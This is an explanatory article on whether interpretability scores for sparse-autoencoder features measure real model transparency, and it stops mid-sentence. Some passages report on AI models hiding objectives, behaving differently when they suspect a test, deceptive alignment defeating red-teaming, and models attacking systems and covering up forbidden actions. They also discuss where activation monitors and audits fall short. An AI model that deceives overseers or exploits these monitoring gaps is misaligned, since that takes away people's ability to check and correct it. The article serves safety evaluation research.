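# Interpretability scores and model transparency: testing whether one measures the other

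## Models, explanations and scores

Interpretability researchers try to explain, in terms a person can follow, how an AI model turns its inputs into its outputs. This work is necessary because engineers don't write the inside of a neural network by hand. They choose a training procedure that sets millions or billions of numerical parameters, and the finished model comes with no description of what those parameters do. A large model has too many parts for anyone to inspect one by one, so researchers often give their findings an interpretability score, a number intended to express how easy it is to understand a model, a part of it or an explanation of it.

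Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, computed many such scores. They extracted a set of "features" from the internal state of a small language model. These are patterns that are strongly present on some pieces of text and absent on others. Given text on which one of these features was active, OpenAI's language model GPT-4 described the feature as "instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'". A language model then predicted, from this description alone, how active the feature would be on further text. The feature's score is the correlation between the predicted and true values. It was 0.55, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no better than guessing.

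The score of 0.55 shows that the description about the letter W carries real information about when the feature is active. It doesn't measure what the model does with the feature, which later layers might rely on heavily or ignore. It also doesn't prove that the feature stands for a single thing. The next feature on the same list responds to the number 5 and, more weakly, to personal names and some nouns. It scored 0.57, because an accurate description of a mixture predicts activity as well as an accurate description of a single concept. Another feature on the list got the plausible-sounding description "actions performed by a subject or object" but scored −0.11.

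People who hope to use interpretability for safety need transparency, meaning that a reader can learn from an explanation how the model produces its behaviour, even in cases nobody has tested. A good guess at when a feature is active is not enough. It is an open question how far a high score is evidence of transparency.

### Activations, neurons and features

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token, every layer of the network computes a list of numbers called activations. In the simplest case, each number is the output of one neuron, and the list can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron.

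Some neurons stand for a single concept, but in language models they seem to be rare. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of a neuron for the concept of blue. Its activation is high on the word "blue" and close to zero elsewhere, and turning it up or down by hand shifts the model's output towards or away from blue things. A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is called polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a very small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server).

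One likely cause is that networks represent more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) trained tiny networks to store five features in two dimensions. Two dimensions have room for only two directions at right angles, so storing all five features makes them overlap and interfere. Networks use superposition when each feature is rarely present, because two features then seldom occur together and the interference does little harm.

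Training can favour neurons that mix concepts a person would keep apart, even in a network with no superposition, as Bricken and colleagues show with a small calculation. Suppose one on/off neuron must help predict the next token, and four equally common situations, A to D, each call for a different token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model is right a quarter of the time and otherwise guesses among three tokens, for an average loss (the penalty that training minimises) of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is lower, at ln 2, about 0.7.

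Researchers have therefore mostly stopped treating the neuron as the unit to explain. They look instead for directions in the space of activations, which are weighted combinations of many neurons, and call these features. Barez and colleagues define the term strictly, requiring that a feature's activation predict the presence of a concept and causally affect how the model expresses it. Others often use the word more loosely, for whatever an extraction method produces. The difference matters for scores because the 0.55 for the W feature concerns only prediction. Barez and colleagues also count any reusable unit of information as a concept. Some of the units a network uses may have no natural description in human language, and no one-line explanation of those could be accurate.

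The most common extraction method is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small extra network that researchers train on a model's activations. It has two jobs that pull against each other. It must rebuild each list of activations as a sum of features drawn from a large dictionary, and it must use only a few features each time. In the version that Cunningham and colleagues used, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x}) = \|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \alpha\,\|\mathbf{c}\|_1$$

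where **x** is the original list of activations, **x̂** is the rebuilt one and **c** holds the amount of each feature in the sum. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second charges for every feature in use, at a price that the researcher sets through α. The dictionary can be very large: Bricken and colleagues drew up to 131,072 features out of a layer with 512 neurons.

This formula has no term for human understanding or for what the model does next. It is reasonable to hope that a sum with few terms will consist of terms a person can name, but that needs a separate check. Bricken and colleagues listed what they would want from a good decomposition: a sensible description of when each feature is active, an equally sensible description of its downstream effects that fits the first description, and coverage of a significant share of what the layer does. They also looked for a single,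 easily measured quantity that would show whether an SAE was working, and reported finding nothing satisfactory. An explanation score like the one for the W feature assesses only the description of when a feature is active. Three years later, Barez and colleagues still warn that many extracted features may be non-causal or illusory.

### Families of scores

Researchers now compute several quite different numbers under the heading of interpretability.

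- Explanation scores, or auto-interpretability scores when language models do both the writing and the testing, measure how well a description of a feature predicts when the feature is active.
- Reconstruction scores measure how closely an SAE rebuilds the original activations, usually alongside a count of how many features it needs to do so.
- Circuit size is the number of parts in a circuit, meaning a small piece of a network that researchers believe carries out a particular behaviour, and a lower number counts as more understandable.
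- Simulatability tests give a reader an explanation and ask what the model will do on a given input.
- User studies measure whether people do some task better, such as catching a model's mistakes, when they have the explanation in front of them.

Explanation scores are the most widely used of these for SAE features. They go back to OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* of May 2023, which was released with GPT-4's explanations for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2. Several variants have since appeared. Depending on the variant, the scoring model predicts the strength of the activation on each token, picks out the passages on which the feature is active, or judges whether marked tokens fit the description. All of them test a written description of a feature. A reconstruction score doesn't use descriptions, so an SAE can score well on it with features that nobody can describe.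 Two papers that both report a method as "more interpretable" may therefore be reporting different kinds of results.

### Transparency and explanation after the fact

That complaint is older than SAEs. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) observed that machine learning papers used the word "interpretability" as if it had a technical meaning, when it had none. He divided the term into two broad ideas. Transparency is some understanding of a model's mechanism. Post-hoc interpretability is useful information extracted from a trained model, which need not reveal the mechanism.

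Lipton distinguishes three levels of transparency. A whole model is simulatable if a person could take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation to the prediction in reasonable time. (The simulatability tests described above require less, because the reader only has to get the answer right, not retrace the steps.) A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation, as when a node in a decision tree corresponds to "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". Algorithmic transparency concerns the learning procedure. Training a linear model provably leads to a unique solution, even on unseen data, but Lipton saw no comparable guarantee for deep networks.

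He did not think that simple kinds of model are automatically transparent. A linear model with thousands of inputs, or an unwieldy list of rules, can be less transparent than a compact neural network. Even a parameter that looks self-explanatory can mislead. For example, the weight linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or weak immunity.

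Post-hoc explanations include pictures of what activates a part of the network, lists of similar past cases, and text. Lipton's example of text is a game-playing system with a separate model that describes the player's strategy in words. The developers trained this model to reproduce human players' explanations, so its output may sound right without describing how the system chose its moves. Lipton warned that anyone who tunes explanations to satisfy an audience may end up, deliberately or not, with "misleading but plausible explanations".

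SAE research aims for decomposability, which means breaking a network into parts that each have a meaning. But the score rates the sentence GPT-4 wrote about the letter W, which is a post-hoc text explanation. A researcher who cites the score as evidence of progress towards a decomposable network assumes that the sentence describes a working part of the network.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

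Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, gave the two sides of Lipton's warning their usual names, plausibility and faithfulness. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. To show why the two must be kept separate, they describe a judge who sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may rely on reasoning that did not produce the forecast, which may well be worse than having no explanation.

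Their argument implies that asking people to rate explanations measures only plausibility. People cannot tell by looking whether an explanation is faithful, because if they already understood the model, they would not need the explanation.

Better user performance does not show that explanations are faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights words as the supposed reasons for its answer. It highlights random content words when the answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though every explanation is false. Most user studies therefore cannot be read as evidence about a model's workings.

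Simulatability tests fare somewhat better. If an explanation leads a reader to expect different outputs from the ones the model gives, something is wrong with the explanation. Correct predictions are weaker evidence that an explanation is faithful. Inferring faithfulness from them requires what Jacovi and Goldberg call the model assumption, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Taken literally, this is false, since there are many ways to compute the same function, and two processes that agree on every tested input can differ on the next one.

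Any explanation shorter than the model loses information, so a determined critic can always find an input where the two diverge. Rather than give up on faithfulness, they propose asking how faithful an explanation is, and for which models, tasks and inputs. Six years later, researchers still have no agreed way to answer that question. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers assess faithfulness through proxies that rest on different assumptions, and that the results can vary with the task and the model.

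### Reliability and validity

Psychologists, education researchers and political scientists have long had to measure constructs, which are things they cannot observe directly, such as intelligence or socioeconomic status. They choose something observable, such as income, and assume it is linked to the construct. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brought this approach to computer science, where people often forget the assumption and treat the number as the construct itself. The paper is about fairness, but interpretability is also a construct.

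A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives similar results. Jacobs and Wallach cite an experienced New York teacher whose "effectiveness" score was 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. His teaching probably hadn't changed that much. Interpretability scores have a similar problem. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) found in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* that incidental choices, such as which text samples the scoring model is given, changed explanation scores more than the design of the SAE did.

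A measurement is valid if it captures the construct it is supposed to capture. In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) treat random error as a problem of reliability and systematic error as a problem of validity. They study language models used as judges, which auto-interpretability scores depend on, and find that researchers have paid much more attention to whether these judges are consistent than to whether they are right.

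A model can predict accurately without measuring what it is meant to measure. *What Do Learned Models Measure?* (Žliobaitė, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of two thermometers that use a learned model to convert sensor readings to temperature. Both pass the usual tests of predictive accuracy, yet they disagree by an amount that depends on the temperature. At least one of them is measuring something other than temperature, and the accuracy tests did not reveal this. Explanation scores also measure predictive accuracy, so the same concern applies to them.

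Jacobs and Wallach break validity down into components, and five of them are especially useful for judging an interpretability score.

Content validity is the extent to which a measure covers the whole construct. An average interpretability score over all the features in an SAE may lack it, because the average counts each feature equally. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) found that the features contributing most to the total activation are systematically less interpretable than the rest, so the average overstates how interpretable those features are.

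A score has convergent validity if it agrees with already validated measures of the same construct. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) put GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2 neurons to stricter tests, including interventions on the neurons, and found that even the most confident explanations had high error rates and little to no causal efficacy. Agreement can also be worthless as evidence, because two scores that share a flaw will correlate.

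A measure lacks discriminant validity when it captures something other than the construct it is meant to measure. An explanation score should depend on the explanation, but *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) shows that a rule that only counts marked tokens can outscore the language models that read the explanation.

A measure has predictive validity if it helps predict related facts that did not go into it. A correct description of a feature should help predict what happens when someone removes the feature from the model. Cunningham and colleagues found a feature that is active on apostrophes, and removing it mainly made the model less likely to predict an "s" next. They selected this feature as one of a handful for close study, so the result shows that such predictions can succeed but gives little idea of how often they do.

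Hypothesis validity is the extent to which measurements support substantive hypotheses about the construct. One such hypothesis is that SAE features are easier to understand than single neurons or random directions. The scores that Cunningham and colleagues computed support it clearly in the early layers of their model but barely at all in the last one. SAEs may work less well in the last layer, or late features may be best described by their effect on the output, which the scoring procedure does not measure. The scores alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

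Validity in this framework is always a matter of degree and is relative to an explicitly defined construct. Jacobs and Wallach add that where people understand a construct in conflicting ways, as they do fairness, whoever measures it has to state which understanding they mean. Lipton likewise argued that any claim about interpretability should fix a specific definition, and that a claim based on post-hoc explanations should also state its objective and give evidence that the explanations achieve it.

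## Stating the safety claim a score must support

The same interpretability score can be good evidence for one claim about a model and no evidence for another. Suppose a researcher finds a feature in a language model, labels it "deception" and gets an explanation score of 0.9. The score is good evidence that the feature is active on text about deception, but hardly any evidence about whether the model deceives people. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) found features for lying and power-seeking in Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model made by Anthropic. They warned readers not to make too much of this, since knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things.

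The claims people want to make for safety form a rough ladder, from the least demanding to the most.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Common score that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| This part responds to X | Text with X and text without it, at all levels of activation | Explanation score |
| This part causes X | Interventions that change the part and record what happens to the output | Size and consistency of the effect |
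| The explanation predicts behaviour on new inputs | Predictions made in advance, on inputs unlike those behind the explanation | Simulatability |
| The explanation covers all that matters | An account of what it leaves out | Reconstruction score, indirectly |
| The model has no hidden objective | Unsuccessful searches, by methods with a known success rate | None directly; success at finding planted objectives comes closest |
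| All this holds when the model suspects a test | The same checks, with the suspicion measured or removed | None directly; rates of test awareness show the size of the problem |

The order is only rough. For example, someone can predict a model's behaviour well without knowing which part causes it.

### Responding to a concept and causing a behaviour

Templeton and colleagues tried to establish two claims about each feature they examined closely. The first, specificity, is that the concept is reliably present whenever the feature is active. The second, influence on behaviour, is that changing the feature's activation changes the output in a relevant way. To check specificity, they had another model, Claude 3 Opus, grade passages on which the feature was active, from 0 (irrelevant to the text) to 3 (cleanly identifies the text). They began with four features, including one for the Golden Gate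 Bridge. They chose these four for their straightforward interpretations and did not present them as typical.

Specificity doesn't measure how often a feature misses its concept. A feature that is active on one in ten mentions of the bridge, and on nothing else, is perfectly specific. Missing that many cases would be a serious fault in a deception feature meant as an alarm. A score computed only from passages on which the feature is active can't reveal these misses, so the test also needs passages that contain the concept but don't activate the feature.

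Causal claims need interventions, but the results are often hard to interpret. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, describe three common problems. Changing one feature may alter several behaviours at once. The same change may work on one input and fail on a similar one. Several different features may each appear to control the same behaviour, with no principled way to tell which is the real mechanism. An average effect can hide all three problems, so the evidence for a causal claim must include the spread of effects across inputs and a check for side effects.

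### Predicting behaviour on new inputs

Lee and colleagues use machine translation to show how an explanation can fit all the available data and still be wrong. A model translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish, which requires it to choose a gender, and writes "El doctor". A researcher wants to know whether it chose the masculine because the sentence is about a doctor, which would be a sign of bias. Suppose that in the training data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor, and that one neuron determines whether the model writes "el". The descriptions "active on doctors" and "active on men" then fit the neuron equally well, but only the first implies that the model is biased.

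Both descriptions would get the same explanation score on this data, and on a held-out sample from the same source, however many sentences the researcher tried. The researcher needs sentences for which the two descriptions lead to different predictions, such as one about a female doctor or a male nurse. For a claim about new inputs, how the test inputs differ from the old ones matters more than how many there are.

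Without a comparison, an explanation can look better than it is, even when the inputs are well chosen. *Pando* (2026), a study of whether interpretability methods work on models that don't explain themselves, warns that evaluations can reward a plausible explanation that doesn't improve anyone's predictions. They can also credit interpretability with information that a user could have got by asking the model. A fair test therefore needs a comparison group that can question the model but has no access to its internals.

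### Covering all that matters

Researchers usually summarise a large set of features by their average score, which barely changes when one feature scores badly. Suppose 9,999 of 10,000 features score 0.90 and the other, which drives some dangerous behaviour, scores 0. The mean is 0.89991, only 0.00009 lower than if every feature scored 0.90. About 111 features would have to score 0 to lower the mean by 0.01. If researchers score only a random sample of 500 features to save money, there is a 95% chance that the dangerous one isn't in it.

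Listing the lowest-scoring features is better than reporting only the mean, but readers still couldn't tell the dangerous feature from the others that lack a good description.

A dangerous feature may also be missing from the dictionary, in which case it has no explanation score and can't lower the mean. Templeton and colleagues reported that their SAEs, the largest of which had about 34 million features, accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. That leaves up to 35% unexplained, and they acknowledged that their set of features was incomplete. The percentage doesn't show whether the unexplained part is noise or something important.

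Another way to check coverage is to replace the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measure how much worse the model predicts text. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, a series of forum posts, estimated that this typically made a model using the best SAEs of the time about as good as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Papers made the damage look small because they reported the rise in loss on a linear scale. A rise from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0, because improvements get harder as the loss falls. Bushnaq added that an SAE might capture only half of a model's features, or a tenth, and still raise the loss by only a small fraction of a unit.

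The estimate is for SAEs from 2024, but loss, like any average, can hide large errors that occur rarely. Suppose a missing feature matters on one token in a million and its absence raises the loss there by 5, which is a very large error. The average loss rises by only 0.000005. Such a measure is therefore worst at detecting behaviour that is rare and dangerous.

### Ruling out a hidden objective

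Showing that a model has a hidden objective is much easier than showing that it has none. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, who is optimistic that interpretability can "demonstrate misalignment" but says that "failure to do so tells us little".

How much a clean audit lowers the chance that a model has a hidden objective depends on how often the audit finds such objectives when they exist. Suppose the chance is 10% before the audit, and the audit finds hidden objectives 60% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing, the chance falls to about 4%. If it finds them only 20% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance only to about 8%. In both cases, a positive finding would settle the matter because there are no false alarms. Researchers can estimate the success rate by planting objectives in models and asking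 auditors to find them, as one team did, but an objective that arose by itself in training might be harder to find than a planted one.

All of this evidence is harder to interpret when the model suspects it is being tested. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool that translates activations into text. The researchers used it to audit Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so. They supported these findings with independent methods.

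If a model suspects a test in every evaluation, an evaluator can't tell from the results whether it behaves well in general or only when it thinks someone is checking. Finding out requires cases where the model doesn't suspect a test. The evaluator could look for tests in which the internal signs of suspicion are absent, or suppress those signs and see whether the behaviour changes. Both approaches depend on having identified the signs correctly, which is itself an interpretability claim that needs support.

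### Why look inside at all

Lee and colleagues argue against judging models by their behaviour alone because, of two models that behave identically, one may rely on sound reasoning and the other on a brittle shortcut that will fail when circumstances change. Barez and colleagues note that red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, is not robust to deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims.

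One of Lee and colleagues' examples is natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. Researchers discovered that models could often get the right answer after seeing only one of the two sentences, which meant that the popular datasets contained shortcuts. Later work showed that models trained on both sentences don't necessarily use those shortcuts. High accuracy couldn't show whether a model was using them, and researchers had to design further tests by hand to learn more.

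Lee and colleagues propose treating interpretability as a form of evaluation in its own right, with three uses that each have their own standard. The first is finding the cause of a known fault to guide its repair, which requires a falsifiable explanation, one that an intervention could prove wrong. The second is detecting faulty reasoning behind a correct answer, which requires a reproducible method, one that identifies the same mechanism across repeated runs and slightly altered inputs. The third is anticipating failures that nobody has yet seen, which requires an explanation that leads to testable predictions.

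They themselves judge that no current family of methods meets all three standards. In their view, SAEs fail on reproducibility and may or may not meet the other two. Probing, which trains a simple classifier to detect a concept in the activations, passes on reproducibility and gets a "maybe" on the rest. Attention maps, which show how strongly a model weights different parts of its input, fail all three. They therefore make a case for what interpretability could contribute, but offer little reassurance about current methods.

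Because similar behaviour can have different causes, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect, an explanation of one model may not apply to another. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that even a perfectly faithful explanation describes just one of many models that training could have produced. It cites work in which models of nearly identical accuracy had contradictory explanations, with the same input counting for an outcome in one model and against it in another. A developer who retrains a model can't assume that the old explanation still applies, even if every benchmark result stays the same.

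### How far laboratories trust their tools

Laboratories have been fairly open about the limits of their methods. Templeton and colleagues acknowledged in their abstract that they lacked rigorous ways to evaluate whether their features faithfully capture the model's computations. They used the SAE's training loss as a guide to quality because dictionaries with a low loss tended to contain interpretable features, but they had little confidence that it was the best one.

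Anthropic's interpretability team historically aimed to understand neural networks fully, by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these work together. It has since shifted to research that could help safety work immediately or within about 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Google DeepMind's team had already announced a similar shift, towards problems on which it can measure progress directly, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

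One reason for Anthropic's change is that models' written reasoning is becoming a less dependable guide to what they are doing. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. It also warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade. Anthropic wants monitors that read activations, so that they don't depend on what the model writes.

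The company also wants help with investigations. Its models and others have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what led to this.

These claims are more modest than those a complete account of a model would support. A monitor has to respond reliably to signs of trouble, including on inputs its designers never saw, and an investigation has to find the cause of one particular action, but neither has to explain the rest of the network. Even so, Lindsey cautions that tools for translating activations into text, which Anthropic already uses as a basis for monitors, are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

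Supporters of this approach think partial and fallible readings are enough for many purposes. For example, suppose a monitor of written reasoning misses 20% of harmful actions and a monitor of activations misses 50%. If their misses are independent, only 10% of harmful actions get past both, so adding the activation monitor halves the number of misses even though it is too weak to rely on alone. The benefit shrinks if both monitors tend to miss the same actions, and false alarms take up reviewers' time.

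Henry takes this view, describing reading a model's internals as one layer of defence among several. He reports that Nanda doubts any current line of research will provide highly reliable safeguards against superintelligence, but thinks that helping with the systems that come before it would justify the investment.

This is a strong argument for using imperfect tools to raise alarms and investigate incidents, where people can check a reading before acting on it. It doesn't support using them to declare a model safe. Henry concedes that a clean reading could be falsely reassuring. A developer who cites one as grounds for release needs to know how often the method misses what it is meant to detect, and an average explanation score doesn't measure that.

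## Computing a score and checking that it repeats

To compute an explanation score, researchers collect text on which a feature is active, ask a language model to describe what that text has in common, and test the description on further text. OpenAI introduced this procedure for neurons in 2023. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built a version efficient enough for SAEs with millions of features and added several new tests. Each step involves choices unrelated to the feature, and some of them change the score a great deal.

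### Collecting text and writing the explanation

Paulo and colleagues ran ten million tokens of web text through the language model Gemma 2 9B and recorded where each SAE feature was active. In SAEs with about 131,000 features, an average of 15% were never active on this text, so nobody could explain or score them. On text that resembled the training data more closely, the share was 1%.

For each remaining feature, they gave another model, Llama 3.1 70B, 40 snippets of 32 tokens each. They marked the tokens on which the feature was active, listed how active it was, and asked the model for a short description of the pattern. Explaining a million features this way would cost about $200.

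The description depends on which snippets the explaining model is given. One feature was most active on text about buffers, in the sense of something that separates or protects, and weakly active on words such as "buff" and "Buffy". From the strongest snippets alone, the model described only the protective sense, and the description scored 0.74 on detection, one of the tests below. From snippets across the whole range of activation, it produced a description that included the other words and scored 0.93. For a second feature, the strongest snippets gave the better result, a clear description about food that scored 0.89. The wider sample led to a vague description about prepositions and articles that scored 0.54, barely better than guessing. A low score can therefore mean that the explaining model missed the feature's pattern, even a simple one.

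Marking the active tokens doesn't always help, because the words that caused the activation may come earlier in the text. *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) notes that in such cases explaining models often produce generic explanations, such as "variety of words on variety of topics". Its method traces which earlier tokens contributed to the activation and shows the explaining model only those tokens.

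### Simulation

In OpenAI's original test, called simulation, a language model reads the explanation and predicts how active the neuron or feature will be on each token of some text. The score is the Pearson correlation between predictions and reality:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)(s_i-\bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)^2}}$$

Here $a_i$ is the true activation on token $i$, $s_i$ is the predicted one, and the bars denote averages. The score lies between −1 and 1. The letter-W feature's 0.55 is a score of this kind. Of the 307,200 neurons OpenAI explained, just over 1,000 scored at least 0.8, and the vast majority scored poorly.

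A perfect correlation means that the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the true activations on the tested tokens. The predictions could still all be double the true values, since the formula ignores scale. OpenAI warned that even high-scoring explanations may fail on unfamiliar kinds of text, because they only describe a correlation. These explanations also don't show what the neuron is for. For example, "active on full stops" could predict a neuron's activations perfectly whether the neuron signals that the next word needs a capital letter or counts sentences.

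Simulation is expensive, so researchers usually run it on a small mixture of the strongest snippets and random ones, which biases the result. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates the general problem with a neuron that is active on pets, tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The description "animal" has perfect recall because it covers all three pictures that activate the neuron, but it also covers the three that don't. "Dog" has perfect precision because both dogs activate the neuron, but it misses the cat. A test that uses only strongly activating pictures measures recall and can't tell "animal" from "pet".

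Oikarinen and colleagues ran two checks on 18 evaluation measures. They made correct labels too narrow by deleting half of them at random, or too broad by adding extra ones, and checked whether the score fell. Pearson correlation passed both checks on representative data but failed at least one on the usual mixture of top and random snippets. They also recommend testing an explanation on data that wasn't used to write it, since it may fit only the examples that the explaining model saw.

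### Detection and fuzzing

Paulo and colleagues argue that predicting exact activation strengths is mostly unnecessary for SAE features. SAE features are inactive on nearly all text, so a good explanation mainly needs to separate the passages that activate the feature from those that don't. In their detection test, a language model reads the explanation and predicts whether each passage in a set activates the feature.

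Suppose the judge sees ten passages that activate the feature and ten that don't. It says "yes" to eight of the first ten and "no" to seven of the second. The balanced accuracy is the average of the two success rates:

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{8}{10}+\frac{7}{10}\right) = 0.75$$

Guessing would give 0.5. Some papers instead report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the judge ranks a random activating passage above a random non-activating one, counting ties as half. When all answers are "yes" or "no", the two numbers are the same. In this example, the judge ranks the pair correctly with probability 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 and ties with probability 0.38, so the AUC is 0.56 + 0.38/2 = 0.75.

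An explanation that scores 0.75 would be of little use for finding where in ordinary text the feature is active, because half of the test passages activate the feature and hardly any ordinary text does. According to Paulo and colleagues, most features are active on less than 0.1% of their data. If a feature is active in one passage out of 1,000, a judge with the same success rates will answer "yes" for about 300 of the 999 inactive passages. Since it also misses a fifth of the active ones, only about one "yes" in 375 will be right.

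A judge can get a perfect score on such a small test and still have a high false-alarm rate. One that wrongly marks 26% of inactive passages as active has about a 5% chance of classifying all ten inactive passages correctly. Random inactive passages also tend to be easy to classify. Suppose a feature is active on the word "bank" only in text about rivers. The description "the word bank" could get a perfect score, because few random passages contain the word. Paulo and colleagues suggest testing with passages that activate similar features, which would be harder to tell apart from the active ones.

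Fuzzing is the same kind of test at the level of tokens. The judge is given passages with certain tokens marked, some correctly and some not, and classifies whether the marked tokens fit the explanation. Researchers again report accuracy or AUC. In tests by Paulo and colleagues, the explanation "Verbs that link a subject to additional information" scored 0.90 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection. The judge could recognise the right verbs when they were marked, but the explanation was too vague to show which sentences would activate the feature.

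A perfect fuzzing score doesn't show that a model could use the explanation to find the active tokens without help. An explanation about web addresses that contain query parameters scored 0.97 on fuzzing but only 0.19 on simulation. In the fuzzing test, the marked text was either a web address or something unrelated. In the simulation, the model had to identify which part of the address activated the feature, and the explanation didn't include that information.

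### Purity

Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, developed a score called purity to find out whether a feature's strong activations are exclusive to the concept in its description. A judge rates passages from 0 (the concept is absent) to 2 (it is clearly present), and the researchers discard the ambiguous ones. They then rank the rest by how strongly they activate the feature and compute the average precision:

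$$AP = \sum_j (r_j - r_{j-1})\,p_j$$

$p_j$ is the share of the first $j$ ranked passages that contain the concept, and $r_j$ is the share of all concept passages found among them. For example, suppose four passages are ranked concept, other, concept, other. The first concept passage contributes ½ × 1 and the second ½ × ⅔, for a purity of 0.83. Random rankings score roughly the share of passages that contain the concept, so the chance level for purity varies with that share.

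A purity of 1 means that every passage with the concept activates the feature more than every passage without it. A feature that responds to both tax law and birdsong could still score 1, because Puri and colleagues deliberately allow a description to list unrelated topics, as long as it covers everything the feature responds to.

Many existing descriptions of Llama 3.1 8B's features had high simulation scores but low purity. The 10% of features with the best simulation scores had worse purity than the sample as a whole, so simulation and purity measure different things. Paulo and colleagues found similar disagreements when they scored 800 explanations in several ways. Simulation had a rank correlation of 0.75 with fuzzing but only 0.44 with detection.

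They also asked people to rate how well 81 explanations fitted the text. Fuzzing scores correlated best with the human ratings (0.69), followed by simulation (0.60) and detection (0.59). But neither the scores nor the ratings measure what the model does with the feature.

### Scoring a feature's effects

Some features are easier to describe by what they do to the output. Paulo and colleagues found one that makes the model produce words about reputation, although the text that activates it has no simple pattern. For such cases they proposed intervention scoring. They change the feature while the model writes, and ask how much more likely a scoring model finds the explanation after reading the result:

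$$S = \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(\mathbf{z}\mid\text{text with the change})\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(\mathbf{z}\mid\text{text without it})\big]$$

Here $\mathbf{z}$ is the explanation. Features with low fuzzing scores did slightly better on this test on average, so discarding every feature with a low explanation score would lose some that have an understandable effect.

This score comes closest to the causal claims that safety work needs, but it has no natural maximum and is easy to inflate. A strong enough intervention can make the model repeat the same few words, which is easy to describe. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare only interventions of equal strength, measured by how far each one shifts the model's predictions. A high score also doesn't show that the model uses the feature in the same way without the intervention.

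### Explained variance

The usual reconstruction score is explained variance, which *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) defines as

$$EV = 1-\frac{\sum_i\|\mathbf{x}_i-\hat{\mathbf{x}}_i\|_2^2}{\sum_i\|\mathbf{x}_i-\bar{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2}$$

where $\mathbf{x}_i$ is a list of activations, $\hat{\mathbf{x}}_i$ is the SAE's reconstruction and $\bar{\mathbf{x}}$ is the average over all inputs. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and an SAE that always returned the average would score 0. Not every paper uses quite the same formula. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) replaces the squared error by its variance, so a reconstruction that is wrong by the same amount every time loses nothing.

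An SAE can explain nearly all the variance and still miss much of what matters. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes SAEs for the model Qwen 2.5 7B that explain 99.96% of the variance. Almost all of the variance lies along a single direction, which the SAEs reconstruct nearly exactly. The remaining directions, which the paper calls content, carry only about 0.1% of the total variance, so the SAEs can leave 33% of that unexplained with hardly any effect on the score.

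Even a score of 1 wouldn't guarantee understanding. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) point out in *SAEBench* that an SAE with unlimited features could use a separate feature for every input. It would reconstruct every input perfectly with one active feature at a time, but reveal nothing about how the model works.

Karvonen and colleagues also use a related score, loss recovered, which measures how well the model still predicts text when it has to use the reconstruction:

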